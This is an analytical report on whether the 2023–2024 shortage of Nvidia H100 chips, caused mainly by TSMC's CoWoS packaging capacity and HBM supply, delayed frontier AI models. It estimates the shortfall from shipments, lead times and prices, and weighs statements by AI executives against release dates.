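# Whether the 2023–2024 AI chip shortage slowed frontier AI progress

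## What the shortage was and what it would mean for it to slow progress

From spring 2023 to about mid-2024, companies that ordered Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training large AI models, often waited many months for delivery. Nvidia designs the chip and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it. When orders jumped after the success of the chatbot ChatGPT, TSMC could not assemble H100s fast enough. Several heads of AI companies complained publicly that they lacked chips. It is harder to establish whether the shortage also held back the most advanced AI models, because AI kept improving throughout and no one can observe how fast it would have improved with more chips. The episode may also be an imperfect guide to what a much larger loss of chips would do.

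### What the chip does

The H100 is an AI accelerator, a chip built to train and run AI models. A model stores what it has learned as billions of numbers, and most of the work of training or running it is multiplying large tables of numbers. The H100 has hundreds of small units that do only this, all at the same time. NVIDIA (2022) gave the H100's peak speed as about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, roughly three times that of its predecessor, the A100.

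That is still far too slow for one chip to train a large model alone. Researchers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took around 2e25 FLOP, a 2 followed by 25 zeros. A single H100 at peak speed would need about 630 years to do that many. Real runs fall well short of peak speed. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, at 4e25 FLOP, on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At peak speed those chips could have done about 1e26 operations in that time, so the run averaged roughly 40% of peak.

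All the chips in a training run work on the same model and exchange results throughout. A developer with half as many chips must train for about twice as long or train a smaller model. But Epoch AI doubts that developers will let a run last more than a year, because better methods would overtake it.

### Making an H100

TSMC first prints the processor, or logic die, on a disc of silicon (a wafer) at a factory in Tainan, Taiwan. The die measures 814 square millimeters, close to the largest area the printing machines can expose at once.

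A processor this fast would sit idle much of the time if it had to fetch data from ordinary memory, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips, typically eight high, with wires running vertically through the silicon and a controller at the bottom. Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Capacity Constraints*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explain that each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times as wide as that of an ordinary server memory module. The main version of the H100 has five working stacks. In mid-2023, SK Hynix of South Korea made over 95% of the HBM generation that most H100s used.

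So many connections will not fit on a normal circuit board. The die and the stacks have to sit millimeters apart on an interposer, a thin sheet of silicon with very fine wiring. TSMC mounts them using a process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". According to TechPowerUp (2023), the first stage joins the processor and memory, and the second fixes the assembly to a substrate, the base that goes onto the server's board. Server makers then usually mount eight H100s in one machine and add networking, storage and power supplies. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a market survey that relied heavily on unnamed people in the industry, gives one estimate of about six months from the start of production to a chip ready for sale.

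Output is limited by the scarcest input, which in 2023 was packaging. Logic dies are made on the same lines as processors for phones and personal computers, and demand for those was weak. Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC was using less than 70% of the relevant capacity. Nvidia even had wafers made early and stored at TSMC until the packaging lines could take them. CoWoS and HBM had no comparable slack. AI chips already took most of the output, so there was little other production to displace, and the boom had used up the spare capacity by the end of March.

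Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. At those shares, doubling AI chip orders would nearly double demand for packaging but only modestly increase demand for advanced wafers.

Nvidia also could not easily take its packaging elsewhere. Other firms offered similar services but were reluctant to expand. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reported that analysts attributed this to expensive equipment, thin margins, and the risk that one failed assembly would ruin a costly processor and all the memory around it.

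### From ChatGPT to the easing of 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, the surge in demand for AI chips reached TSMC's packaging business. In TSMC's *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), held on April 20, the finance chief said packaging revenue would fall that year because of weak demand. Minutes later, chief executive C. C. Wei said a customer had phoned in the previous two days to ask for a big increase in CoWoS packaging capacity.

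By July the situation had reversed. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the company could easily make the dies but was struggling to fill all the packaging orders. He said TSMC would double CoWoS capacity in 2024, and he expected some relief towards the end of that year. An Nvidia vice president also blamed packaging in August, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). In September TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the shortage was of CoWoS capacity, not AI chips. He said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and should catch up in a year and a half.

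Some buyers got relief much sooner. By February 2024, TrendForce (2024) reported, waits had dropped from a peak of 8–11 months to 3–4 months, and companies that had stocked up on H100s were reselling them. Yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still assuring investors that month that the company shared out its chips "fairly", according to Robison (2024) in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*. Developers of large models, including OpenAI, had the least relief and were still short of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Buyers of Nvidia's highest-end H100 AI GPU are reportedly reselling them*. Waits later fell to 8–12 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* (2024).

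Mid-2024 is therefore a reasonable end date for the H100 shortage, but not for AI chip shortages in general. On TSMC's earnings call for the second quarter of 2024, Wei said he expected the supply of AI chips to stay very tight, probably through 2025 (summarized in Constellation Research's *TSMC's Q2*). Shortages of one kind or another have continued since. In March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang argued in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) that advanced wafers had become the main limit while packaging was easing. Four months later, Wei again told analysts that tight packaging was limiting customers' growth (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

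### Slower than what?

Anyone who says that the shortage slowed AI is comparing the real 2023 and 2024 with an imagined version of those years, often without saying which one. They might imagine that training runs or test scores kept growing at the rate they had up to early 2023. They might imagine that ChatGPT set off the same rush of orders, but TSMC and its suppliers expanded at once and everyone got their chips. Or they might imagine that ChatGPT attracted little attention, orders grew modestly and nobody ran short.

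The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a developer wants to train a model that needs 240,000 chip-months of work (for example, 24,000 chips for ten months). The boom prompts it to order 60,000 chips, but it receives 30,000. Its earlier rate of growth in purchases would have given it 20,000 by this point. Without the boom, a cautious board would have stopped at 15,000.

| World | Chips | Months to train | What happened, by comparison |
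|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 30,000 | 8 | |
| Earlier trend continues | 20,000 | 12 | 4 months faster |
| Same boom, ample supply | 60,000 | 4 | 4 months slower |
| No boom | 15,000 | 16 | 8 months faster |

The shortage delayed this developer by four months, even though the developer finished four months ahead of the trend. Without the shortage, it would have finished eight months ahead.

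The right comparison for this question is a world with the same demand for chips but ample supply, and no data exist for that world. Charts of AI progress can only show the earlier trend, and even a result above that trend might have been higher with more chips. Comparing against a world without the AI boom answers a different question, whether the boom as a whole, including the shortage, sped up AI. In April 2023, TSMC forecast that its packaging revenue would shrink, which suggests that far fewer AI chips would have been made without the boom.

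The gap between what buyers ordered and what they received would overstate the loss, because buyers who expect a queue have reason to order early and order extra. The resales of early 2024 suggest that some did. Wei said in 2026 of customers' forecasts, each of them sincere, that "all the truth together is not a truth." If the hypothetical developer would have used only 45,000 chips, the shortage delayed it by a little under three months instead of four.

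Many of the unfilled orders also came from buyers who weren't building the most advanced models. Patel and colleagues wrote that buyers in 2023 included startups with no proven business, large companies training models on their own data, and the governments of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. If TSMC had filled every order, a good part of the extra chips would have gone to these buyers.

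### Three things a shortage could slow

"Progress" also needs defining, because a shortage can delay the release of one model without delaying the development of the next. Developers use the same chips to serve customers and to train new models, so a company short of chips can protect one at the expense of the other. In July 2023 Patel and colleagues reported that OpenAI lacked the chips to offer its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, or models that accept longer inputs. This delay mattered to customers, but the technology already existed, and holding back a product may even free chips for training the next model.

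A shortage can also disrupt a developer's next large training run. The developer may start late, once enough chips have arrived, or start on time with fewer chips and settle for a smaller model. Outsiders can't easily see either loss, since a run that nobody started leaves no record. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* quotes Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, as complaining at the time that the shortage was limiting both products and training, but that the limits were "not visible".

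The capability of the best model does not depend only on the size of the largest training run. Better methods can produce the same capability with less computation, which reduces the effect of a shortage. But researchers find those methods by running experiments, which also require chips. The effect also depends on which developers are short of chips. If the leading developer has all the chips it can use, a shortage among its rivals does not change how good the best model is, at least until a rival would have overtaken it.

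### The shortage as a natural experiment

Researchers cannot rerun 2023 with more packaging plants, so the next best option is a natural experiment, an event that wasn't designed as a test but changes one factor enough for them to study the effects. A good natural experiment has a clear start, a group the event didn't affect, and a stable earlier trend for comparison. Later sections cover whether the shortage meets these conditions, but some difficulties are apparent even at first look.

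The start of the shortage at the factory is fairly clear, because the surge in packaging orders dates to within a few weeks. But the boom that caused the shortage also brought money and talent into AI, which helped speed up progress, so a simple before-and-after comparison measures both effects together. Separating them would require a comparison group of developers who shared in the boom but had plenty of chips. Even Google, which designs its own accelerator, the TPU, does not clearly fit. Shilov lists the TPU among the chips that depend on CoWoS, so Google was competing for the same capacity at TSMC, though perhaps with better access.

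Only a handful of developers build frontier models, and they release them at irregular intervals, so a delay of a few months could easily go undetected amid the trend's normal variation.

The effects would also lag the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens about eight weeks before a chip ships, so an H100 that TSMC had no capacity to package in the fall of 2023 would have been missing from a data center around the turn of the year. Installing thousands of chips would take more time, followed by about three months of training and some months of testing. The model that should have used those chips was therefore due in the second half of 2024, after waits for the H100 had already shortened.

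## How short supply was: shipments, packaging, delivery times and prices

The delay in delivering the missing H100s depended on what share of demand suppliers could meet and how fast their output was growing. Even a factory that fills 90% of its orders never catches up if its output doesn't grow, whereas one that fills only half is just a month behind if its output doubles every month. In 2023 TSMC and Nvidia fell well short of demand but were expanding very quickly, so the shortage probably delayed the average buyer far less than the longest waits suggest.

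### Packaging capacity

On TSMC's July 2023 earnings call, Wei declined to give an exact number for CoWoS capacity. The trade press and market analysts put it at about 8,000 wafers a month in mid-2023, 11,000–15,000 by the end of that year and 35,000–40,000 by the end of 2024. By these estimates, capacity grew to 4.4–5 times its mid-2023 level in eighteen months, or a little under threefold a year.

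The growth rate is more reliable than the capacity levels. TrendForce's *Facing CoWoS Shortage, TSMC’s Taichung Plant Joins Capacity Support* (2023), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, gave a capacity of 150,000 to 300,000 "units" a year. If those units are wafers, the figure is well above 8,000 a month, or 96,000 a year. If they are finished chips, it is far too low, since Nvidia alone sold about 900,000 H100s in 2023. The growth rate is consistent with what Wei told analysts in April 2024, that capacity would "probably more than double" that year, according to TSMC's transcript (2024).

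Demand was growing about as fast. Liu confirmed in early June 2023 that orders for advanced packaging had exceeded capacity (TechNode's *TSMC accelerates investment in advanced packaging to meet surging demand*, 2023). In September he blamed the shortage on a sudden threefold rise in demand for CoWoS (TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Shortage, TSMC Expects Capacity Will Catch Up in 1.5 Years*, 2023). TSMC was still saying in January 2024 that doubling its output was not enough (Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). By April it was outsourcing some of the work to other packaging companies, but Wei said that this was not enough either.

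TSMC expected the shortage to ease in late 2024, then repeatedly pushed that date back. Longport's *TSMC Conference Call*, a brokerage summary of a 2024 call, mentions possible relief in 2026. In October 2024, TSMC said it would double its CoWoS packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand, according to btarunr's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*.

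TSMC's forecasts help explain why it was behind. In July 2023, AI processors for servers brought in about 6% of its revenue, and the company expected that share to reach the low teens in five years. By April 2024, it expected to get there that same year. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. TSMC planned to spend $28–32 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, and only about a tenth of that was for packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

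### The 80% figure

Liu's figure of 80% is the best-known measure of the shortfall, but his wording was imprecise. *TSMC Prediction*, a news post by T0@st that relays a Nikkei Asia interview, quotes him as saying "we try to support about 80%", which describes an aim. Liu did not say what period the figure covered or how TSMC had calculated it.

The 80% figure is for TSMC's customers, which are chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD. Companies that wanted H100s got them from Nvidia, often through a server maker or cloud provider. Nvidia could have received 80% of the packaging it asked for and still filled very different shares of different buyers' orders.

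In the same month, the newspaper that TrendForce cited quoted industry insiders who put the shortfall at more than 20% of demand. This agrees with Liu's estimate, but it was published six days after he spoke, and the insiders may have been repeating him. So 80% is a reasonable central guess for the share of demand met in the fall of 2023, but only a guess. It is weak evidence about early 2024, when TSMC had more capacity and also more orders.

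### How fast shipments grew

Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence of supply. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, the company's revenue from AI computing hardware, excluding networking equipment, was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after. Revenue grew 3.4-fold in the year when the shortage was worst and 2.6-fold in the following year.

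Nvidia also kept beating its own forecasts. On its August 2023 earnings call, it reported quarterly revenue of $13.5 billion, against a forecast of $11 billion, and predicted $16 billion for the next quarter (Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). Revenue that quarter was $18.1 billion (NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results*). Buyers were waiting for every H100, so the higher sales probably meant that more chips had become available than Nvidia had expected. One reason may be the extra capacity and suppliers for CoWoS packaging that its finance chief, Colette Kress, reported on the August call (MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*). Kress also said that supply did not limit the L40S, a less powerful AI chip. The L40S needs neither CoWoS nor high-bandwidth memory, so her remark supports the view that those two were the bottleneck.

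Revenue depends on both price and volume. Epoch AI has estimated quarterly spending on the H100 and the H200, a version with more memory that Nvidia introduced in 2024, and lists the prices it assumed. Dividing spending by price, after adjusting for inflation, gives an approximate number of chips.

| Quarter | Spending on H100s and H200s (billions of 2025 dollars) | Implied number of chips |
|---|---|---|
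| 2023 Q1 | 1.8 | 60,000 |
| 2023 Q2 | 4.9 | 150,000 |
| 2023 Q3 | 8.3 | 260,000 |
| 2023 Q4 | 13.4 | 420,000 |
| 2024 Q1 | 16.1 | 550,000 |
| 2024 Q2 | 18.9 | 650,000 |
| 2024 Q3 | 23.0 | 790,000 |
| 2024 Q4 | 19.6 | 680,000 |

The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database are uncertain, with the high end of most ranges about twice the low end. The total is more certain. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million chips of this generation through October 2025, and Nvidia's chief executive has put the number at 4 million. Both figures exclude versions made for China.

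If Nvidia was meeting 80% of demand in the third quarter of 2023, buyers wanted about 325,000 chips and went without 65,000. That shortfall is four times the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But Nvidia shipped 160,000 more chips in the fourth quarter than in the third.

The total computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 entry by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly six times a year. Computing power is measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with an H100's. The 2023 rate is based on fewer companies, because the data start in 2022 for Nvidia, in 2023 for Google and in 2024 for all other companies.

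Computing power grew sixfold while packaging capacity less than tripled, partly because Nvidia was replacing the A100 with a chip about three times as fast, so each packaging slot yielded more computing power. TSMC also had idle packaging lines at the start of the year, and Nvidia probably took a growing share of total capacity. These gains could not be repeated for long, and from 2024 computing power grew at about the same pace as packaging capacity.

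### From a shortfall to a delay

A simple formula turns the shortfall into time. Suppose suppliers meet a fraction *f* of today's demand, and their output grows by a factor *g* each year. If output today is *S*, demand is *S*/*f*, and after *t* years output will be *S* × *g*^*t*. Output reaches today's demand when *g*^*t* = 1/*f*, which gives

*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *f* = 0.8, the delay is about 1.5 months if supply grows sixfold a year and 2.9 months if it grows 2.5 times a year.

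| Share of demand met | Delay if supply grows 6× a year | Delay if supply grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 months | 1.4 months |
| 80% | 1.5 months | 2.9 months |
| Two thirds | 2.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Half | 4.6 months | 9.1 months |
| One third | 7.4 months | 14.4 months |

If demand grows at the same rate as supply, suppliers stay the same amount of time behind, and each month they deliver the quantity that customers wanted a month and a half (or three months) earlier. The delay does not accumulate, so such a shortage can last a year and still leave buyers only a month and a half behind where they wanted to be. The total stock of chips in data centers is never further behind than that, and at first it is less far behind because buyers already own the chips they bought before the shortage.

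It is less clear which growth rate to use. Unmet demand from the fall of 2023 had to be met by growth in supply over the following months, and that growth was already slowing. Based on quarterly H100 figures and an assumed fill rate of 80%, Nvidia's shipments caught up with demand from the third quarter of 2023 in about 1.4 months. By the same calculation, they took nearly four months to catch up with demand from the first quarter of 2024. But the fill rate may have been higher by then, and sales growth may have slowed because fewer buyers were waiting.

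### Why some buyers waited a year

Delays of one to four months are hard to reconcile with the lead times buyers were quoted in late 2023, which were 36–52 weeks for a server with H100s.

Some of that wait was not due to the shortage, because an H100 took about six months to make. A buyer could get one sooner only if Nvidia had started making it before the order came in, as it evidently had by spring 2024, when waits were down to 8–12 weeks. Lead times for certain components had also become shorter, which Nvidia gave as the reason its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity fell in the quarter to January 2024.

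Most of the difference probably comes from how suppliers allocated the chips. Suppose buyers want 100 chips a month and the factory makes 80. Large customers with long-standing agreements want 70 and get all of them, while everyone else wants 30 and gets 10. After six months the smaller buyers are waiting for 120 chips. At 10 chips a month, a new order will take a year to fill, even though the factory is still meeting 80% of total demand. The smaller buyers' fill rate is one third, for which the formula gives a delay of 7 to 14 months, about what they were quoted.

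The example is simplified, but large customers did take much of the supply. Big cloud companies accounted for more than half of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to January 2024. A long quoted lead time therefore shows how long customers at the back of the queue had to wait, not how long those near the front did. A startup could wait a year while one of Nvidia's biggest customers received its deliveries on schedule.

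Quoted lead times were also forecasts, and they turned out to be too long. A buyer who was quoted a year in November 2023 could have ordered in February 2024, when waits were 3–4 months, and received the servers by May or June, six or seven months after the original quote.

### Orders that overstated demand

How quickly waits fell suggests that the queue was never as long as it looked. In late 2023 Nvidia was selling about 140,000 H100s a month. If every buyer faced a wait of 8–11 months, the queue contained roughly 1.3 million chips. By February 2024 Nvidia was selling about 180,000 a month, and a wait of 3–4 months implies a queue of about 630,000. The queue would have shrunk by some 700,000 chips in about three months. Nvidia sold only around 500,000 in that time, so deliveries could not account for the drop even if nobody had placed a new order.

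Either the long waits applied to only some buyers, as in the example above, or many orders were dropped before being filled. Both are likely. A company that needs 1,000 chips and expects a long wait can place the same order with two server makers and a cloud provider, keep whichever delivery comes first and cancel the others. Suppliers further up the chain then see orders for 3,000 chips. A company that needs 1,000 chips but expects to receive only 80% of its order can also ask for 1,250. If every buyer does that, a supplier with enough chips for 80% of real needs will appear to be meeting only 64% of demand.

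TSMC could not easily tell real orders from inflated ones. On the July 2023 call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan pointed out that customers were booking capacity very aggressively and asked how the company knew the demand was real. Liu called it a "very deep question" and said TSMC had a model that assumed AI chips would make up a certain percentage of data center processors, but nobody had yet checked the model against actual data. He also said TSMC could not predict whether the sudden demand would continue into the next year.

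If a tenth of the orders behind the 80% figure were duplicates or padding, TSMC was meeting about 89% of real demand, and the delay falls to between 0.8 and 1.5 months. Orders also leave out some demand, because some companies will have seen the queue and not ordered, or cut their plans to fit the chips they could expect. If this hidden demand equaled a quarter of stated demand, TSMC was meeting only 64% of the total, and the delay rises to between 3 and 6 months. There is no good evidence on the size of either error.

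### Purchase prices, rental prices and resale

Nvidia's prices are a poor guide to how severe the shortage was, because they did not clearly rise as prices often do in a shortage. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $27,000–35,000 in 2023 and $25,000–32,000 in 2024. Public listings for complete servers came to around $35,000 per chip, with no clear trend. Nvidia's gross margin did rise, from 63% in the quarter to January 2023 to 76% a year later, but that partly reflects cheaper components and a shift toward data center chips, which are more profitable.

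Prices were nearly flat, so buyers competed mainly for earlier places in the queue. When Chan asked whether TSMC would charge more for CoWoS, Wei answered that customers cared most about "supply assurance" at the time.

Rental prices moved much more, because cloud companies could change them at any time. Advertised rates for one H100 reached roughly $8 an hour in 2023, and by late 2024 some sellers were asking around $2. Ignoring the cost of power and the rest of the server, a $30,000 chip in constant use would earn back its purchase price in a little over five months at $8 an hour, compared with about 20 months at $2. The higher rate suggests that Nvidia could have charged considerably more in 2023 and helps explain why companies ordered chips without a firm use for them.

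The fall in rental prices and the resales of early 2024 are good evidence that the general shortage had eased, but weaker evidence that it had eased for frontier developers. Training a large model takes many thousands of chips in one place, joined by a fast network. A company that resells a few hundred H100s or rents them out by the hour does not add to the supply of such clusters, which would explain why developers of large models were still short at the time.

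### Which comparison shows a shortfall

Chip supply did not fall short of the earlier trend. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to January 2023 was $3.6 billion, slightly below its average for that fiscal year, so sales were flat just before the boom. A year later, quarterly revenue was $18.4 billion. If Nvidia's compute revenue had doubled every year, which is a generous estimate of the earlier trend, it would have been $22.6 billion and then $45.2 billion in the two years after the boom began. Actual compute revenue was $38.9 billion and then $102.3 billion.

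The surplus is probably even larger compared with a world without the boom, because TSMC would then have had little reason to double its CoWoS capacity.

AI developers were short of chips only compared with a scenario in which the same boom had met ample supply. The best available figure for that shortfall is about a fifth of demand in the fall of 2023. The shortfall delayed the average buyer by one and a half to three months, and some buyers at the back of the queue by most of a year.

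## What developers said was delayed, and what release dates show

Outsiders would struggle to notice an average delay of a month and a half to three months, but the people running AI companies knew what their teams were waiting for, and several of them said it was chips. Their statements can establish that such delays happened, but not how common they were, and a speaker may be wrong about the cause. Release dates offer a partial check, since a company that says a product is waiting for chips usually releases it eventually.

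### The London meeting

The most detailed account comes from a private meeting in London in late May 2023, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to about 20 developers and startup founders. Raza Habib, who ran the startup Humanloop, published his notes as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023). The post was soon taken down at OpenAI's request, but copies were already circulating, as Kahn reported in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout* (2023). Habib wrote that a lack of GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100) was delaying many of OpenAI's short-term plans and causing most of the slowness and unreliability that customers were complaining about.

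Altman blamed the lack of chips for four gaps in what OpenAI sold through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software use its models:

- Longer context windows. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most GPT-4 customers had 8,000 tokens, and few had the 32,000-token version that OpenAI had announced in March. The model compares every token with every other, so four times the text means about sixteen times as many comparisons.
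- Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a customer's own examples. Cheaper methods existed that train a small add-on and leave the rest of the model alone, but OpenAI was not yet using them.
- Dedicated capacity, a private copy of the model for one customer. It ties up chips even when that customer is idle.
- Image input, which OpenAI had demonstrated with GPT-4 in March.

Altman also gave a provisional list of other improvements for 2023. Most of what he described arrived within six months.

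| Item | Position in May 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000-token context | Few customers had it; too few chips to extend it | 128,000 tokens in preview for all paying developers, November 6, 2023 |
| Fine-tuning | Limited by chips | GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 22, 2023; GPT-4 in a limited trial from November 2023 and in public preview on Microsoft's cloud around May 2024 |
| Dedicated capacity | On sale for a $100,000 commitment, but limited by chips | No launch to date, since it was already on sale |
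| Image input | Planned for 2024, once more chips were running | In preview, November 6, 2023 |
| Cheaper GPT-4 | Top priority for 2023 | Input price cut by two thirds and output price by half, November 6, 2023 |
| API that remembers a conversation | Planned for 2023 | Test version, November 6, 2023 |

The Decoder's *You can now fine-tune three GPT-3.5 models* (2023) gives the August date, and Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service* gives the date for Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI announced everything else at a single event in November.

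Image input and the 32,000-token window had both been announced in March, so the wait for general access was just under eight months. The shortage could account for only part of that wait, because engineering and safety testing would have taken some of the time anyway. Altman had planned image input for 2024, but it arrived eight weeks before the year began.

More chips were probably only part of the reason the shortage eased. Nvidia shipped nearly three times as many H100s in the last quarter of 2023 as in the second, but OpenAI had also made GPT-4 much cheaper to run. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November, accepted four times as much text as the old 32,000-token model at a sixth of the price for input. A company short of chips has a strong reason to make its models more efficient, so the shortage may have sped up the gains that helped relieve it. It had only partly eased, though. OpenAI doubled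 its customers' usage limits at the November event, and about a week later Altman paused new subscriptions to ChatGPT's paid tier because demand had exceeded capacity. Subscriptions reopened in December.

GPT-4 fine-tuning was the only item that was clearly late. In August OpenAI promised it for that fall, but in November it offered only an experimental program. By then, the company's explanation was that fine-tuning was improving GPT-4 much less than it had improved GPT-3.5, not that chips were scarce.

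Habib's notes contain no complaint that a training run had been delayed. Altman said OpenAI would probably double or triple the size of its models each year, because they could not keep growing at the earlier pace.

### Products, training runs and capabilities

Most of Altman's later remarks were also about products. Answering questions on Reddit on October 31, 2024, he said that OpenAI faced hard decisions about how to divide its computing power. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO* connected this to a delay in a voice feature for ChatGPT. In the same session, Kevin Weil, the company's product chief, said OpenAI was holding back its video generator, Sora, because it needed to perfect the model, work on safety, and get more computing power. OpenAI released Sora that December.

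On February 27, 2025, Altman said OpenAI was "out of GPUs" and would have to release its new model, GPT-4.5, in stages. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got it that day, and those on the next plan down were to get it the following week, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Sam Altman Says the Company Is 'Out of GPUs'*. The chip shortage therefore delayed access for the second group by about a week. About a month later, Altman warned users to expect late releases and slow service.

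By then H100s had been fairly easy to buy for more than half a year. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was also short of computing power and made a smaller model the default, according to an interviewee in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. AI companies with fast-growing products seem to complain about chip shortages in most years, so the complaints of 2023 are weaker evidence that 2023 was exceptional.

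Claims about training are rarer and vaguer. According to *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI was short of chips for both training and serving customers, and that if forced to choose he would take more for serving. The same survey quotes an anonymous source who said Microsoft was making its employees queue for GPUs and suspected that OpenAI was taking the supply. If so, the shortage slowed research at Microsoft but spared OpenAI, which had the best model at the time.

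Elon Musk made the most direct claim. In an interview on April 8, 2024, he said that a lack of advanced chips was hampering his company xAI's training of its next model, Grok 2 (HeraldLIVE, *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk*, 2024). He expected training to finish by May, and xAI released the model in August. But he didn't say when it would have been ready with more chips, so the length of the delay is unknown. In any case, xAI was only about a year old and was trying to catch up with the leaders.

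Ten days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said almost the opposite. In *Interview with Dwarkesh Patel on Llama 3, $10B Models, Caesar Augustus* (Zuckerberg and Patel, 2024), he said the GPU shortage was basically over and energy would be the next limit, according to the summary in 3DTested's *AI GPU bottleneck has eased, but now power will constrain AI growth*. Both men could have been right, because a buyer's place in the queue mattered more than the average shortfall, and Meta was one of Nvidia's largest customers while xAI was a newcomer.

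The broadest complaint came from Adam D'Angelo, who said in August 2023 that the shortage was limiting both products and training in unseen ways. He predicted that "things will accelerate once supply meets demand." D'Angelo was in a good position to know, since he sat on OpenAI's board and his company, Quora, ran a service that gave users access to many developers' models. Hidden limits can't be checked against release dates, but his prediction can be partly tested. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale of model ability, have risen faster since September 2024, soon after the H100 shortage eased. However, OpenAI released the first reasoning models that same month, and these models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are the more obvious cause.

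D'Angelo also came closest to saying that the shortage was limiting what AI could do. Altman, Weil and Musk each named a product or model held up by a lack of chips, but none named an ability that their researchers could not develop without more chips. Altman's comments in the London notes suggest that one ability was limited by research instead. He thought context windows of up to a million tokens were plausible within the year, but that anything longer would take a research breakthrough.

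### Who gained from talk of scarcity

Altman had reasons to stress the shortage. In January 2024, he was trying to raise billions of dollars for a network of chip factories while repeatedly saying that OpenAI could not get enough chips, Fortune (2024) reported. The factories were meant to secure supply near the end of the decade, too late to ease the shortage he was describing. In spring 2025, he warned of late releases in the same week that OpenAI completed a $40 billion funding round, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s growing pains expose infrastructure limits that threaten the entire AI industry*. That August, he predicted that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers, according to Roytburg's (2025) *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Musk was in a similar position, since xAI raised $6 billion the month after his interview.

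The London remarks are harder to dismiss on these grounds. Altman was talking privately to paying customers and telling them that poor service would continue. OpenAI then had the notes removed, but it may have objected to something other than the chip shortage, since the notes also covered its plans for open-source models and for competing with its customers. Altman did have a different motive for blaming a worldwide shortage, because it is a more comfortable explanation to give customers with slow service than bad engineering. Still, his claims were specific, and the dates fit them reasonably well.

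People who played down the shortage also had commercial interests. Gennady Pekhimenko, the head of CentML, a startup that sold help with using chips efficiently, told The Information that the real problem was that companies didn't know how to do this.

### The intervals between OpenAI's large models

If the shortage delayed frontier models as well as products, one sign might be an unusually long wait for the next large model. OpenAI is the natural developer to check because it led the field when the shortage began and has numbered its main models in order.

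| Model | Released | Months since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 5 |

The long wait after GPT-4 was still ten months shorter than the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, almost all of which came before the shortage. When reports of a slowdown spread in late 2024, Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that people forget GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and that another jump of that size might take a million GPUs. Nvidia sold about 900,000 H100s in 2023. If that was 80% of what buyers wanted, filling every order would have taken about 1.1 million chips worldwide. On Sevilla's figure, another hundredfold jump was out of reach within two years even without a shortage.

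The measured gap between model generations also depends on which model counts as GPT-4's successor. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI described as more capable, came eight months after GPT-4. GPT-4o followed at 14 months and o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, at 18. If only a full new version number counts, the successor is GPT-5, which came at nearly 29 months. The 21-month range between these options is much larger than the delay in question, which is around two months.

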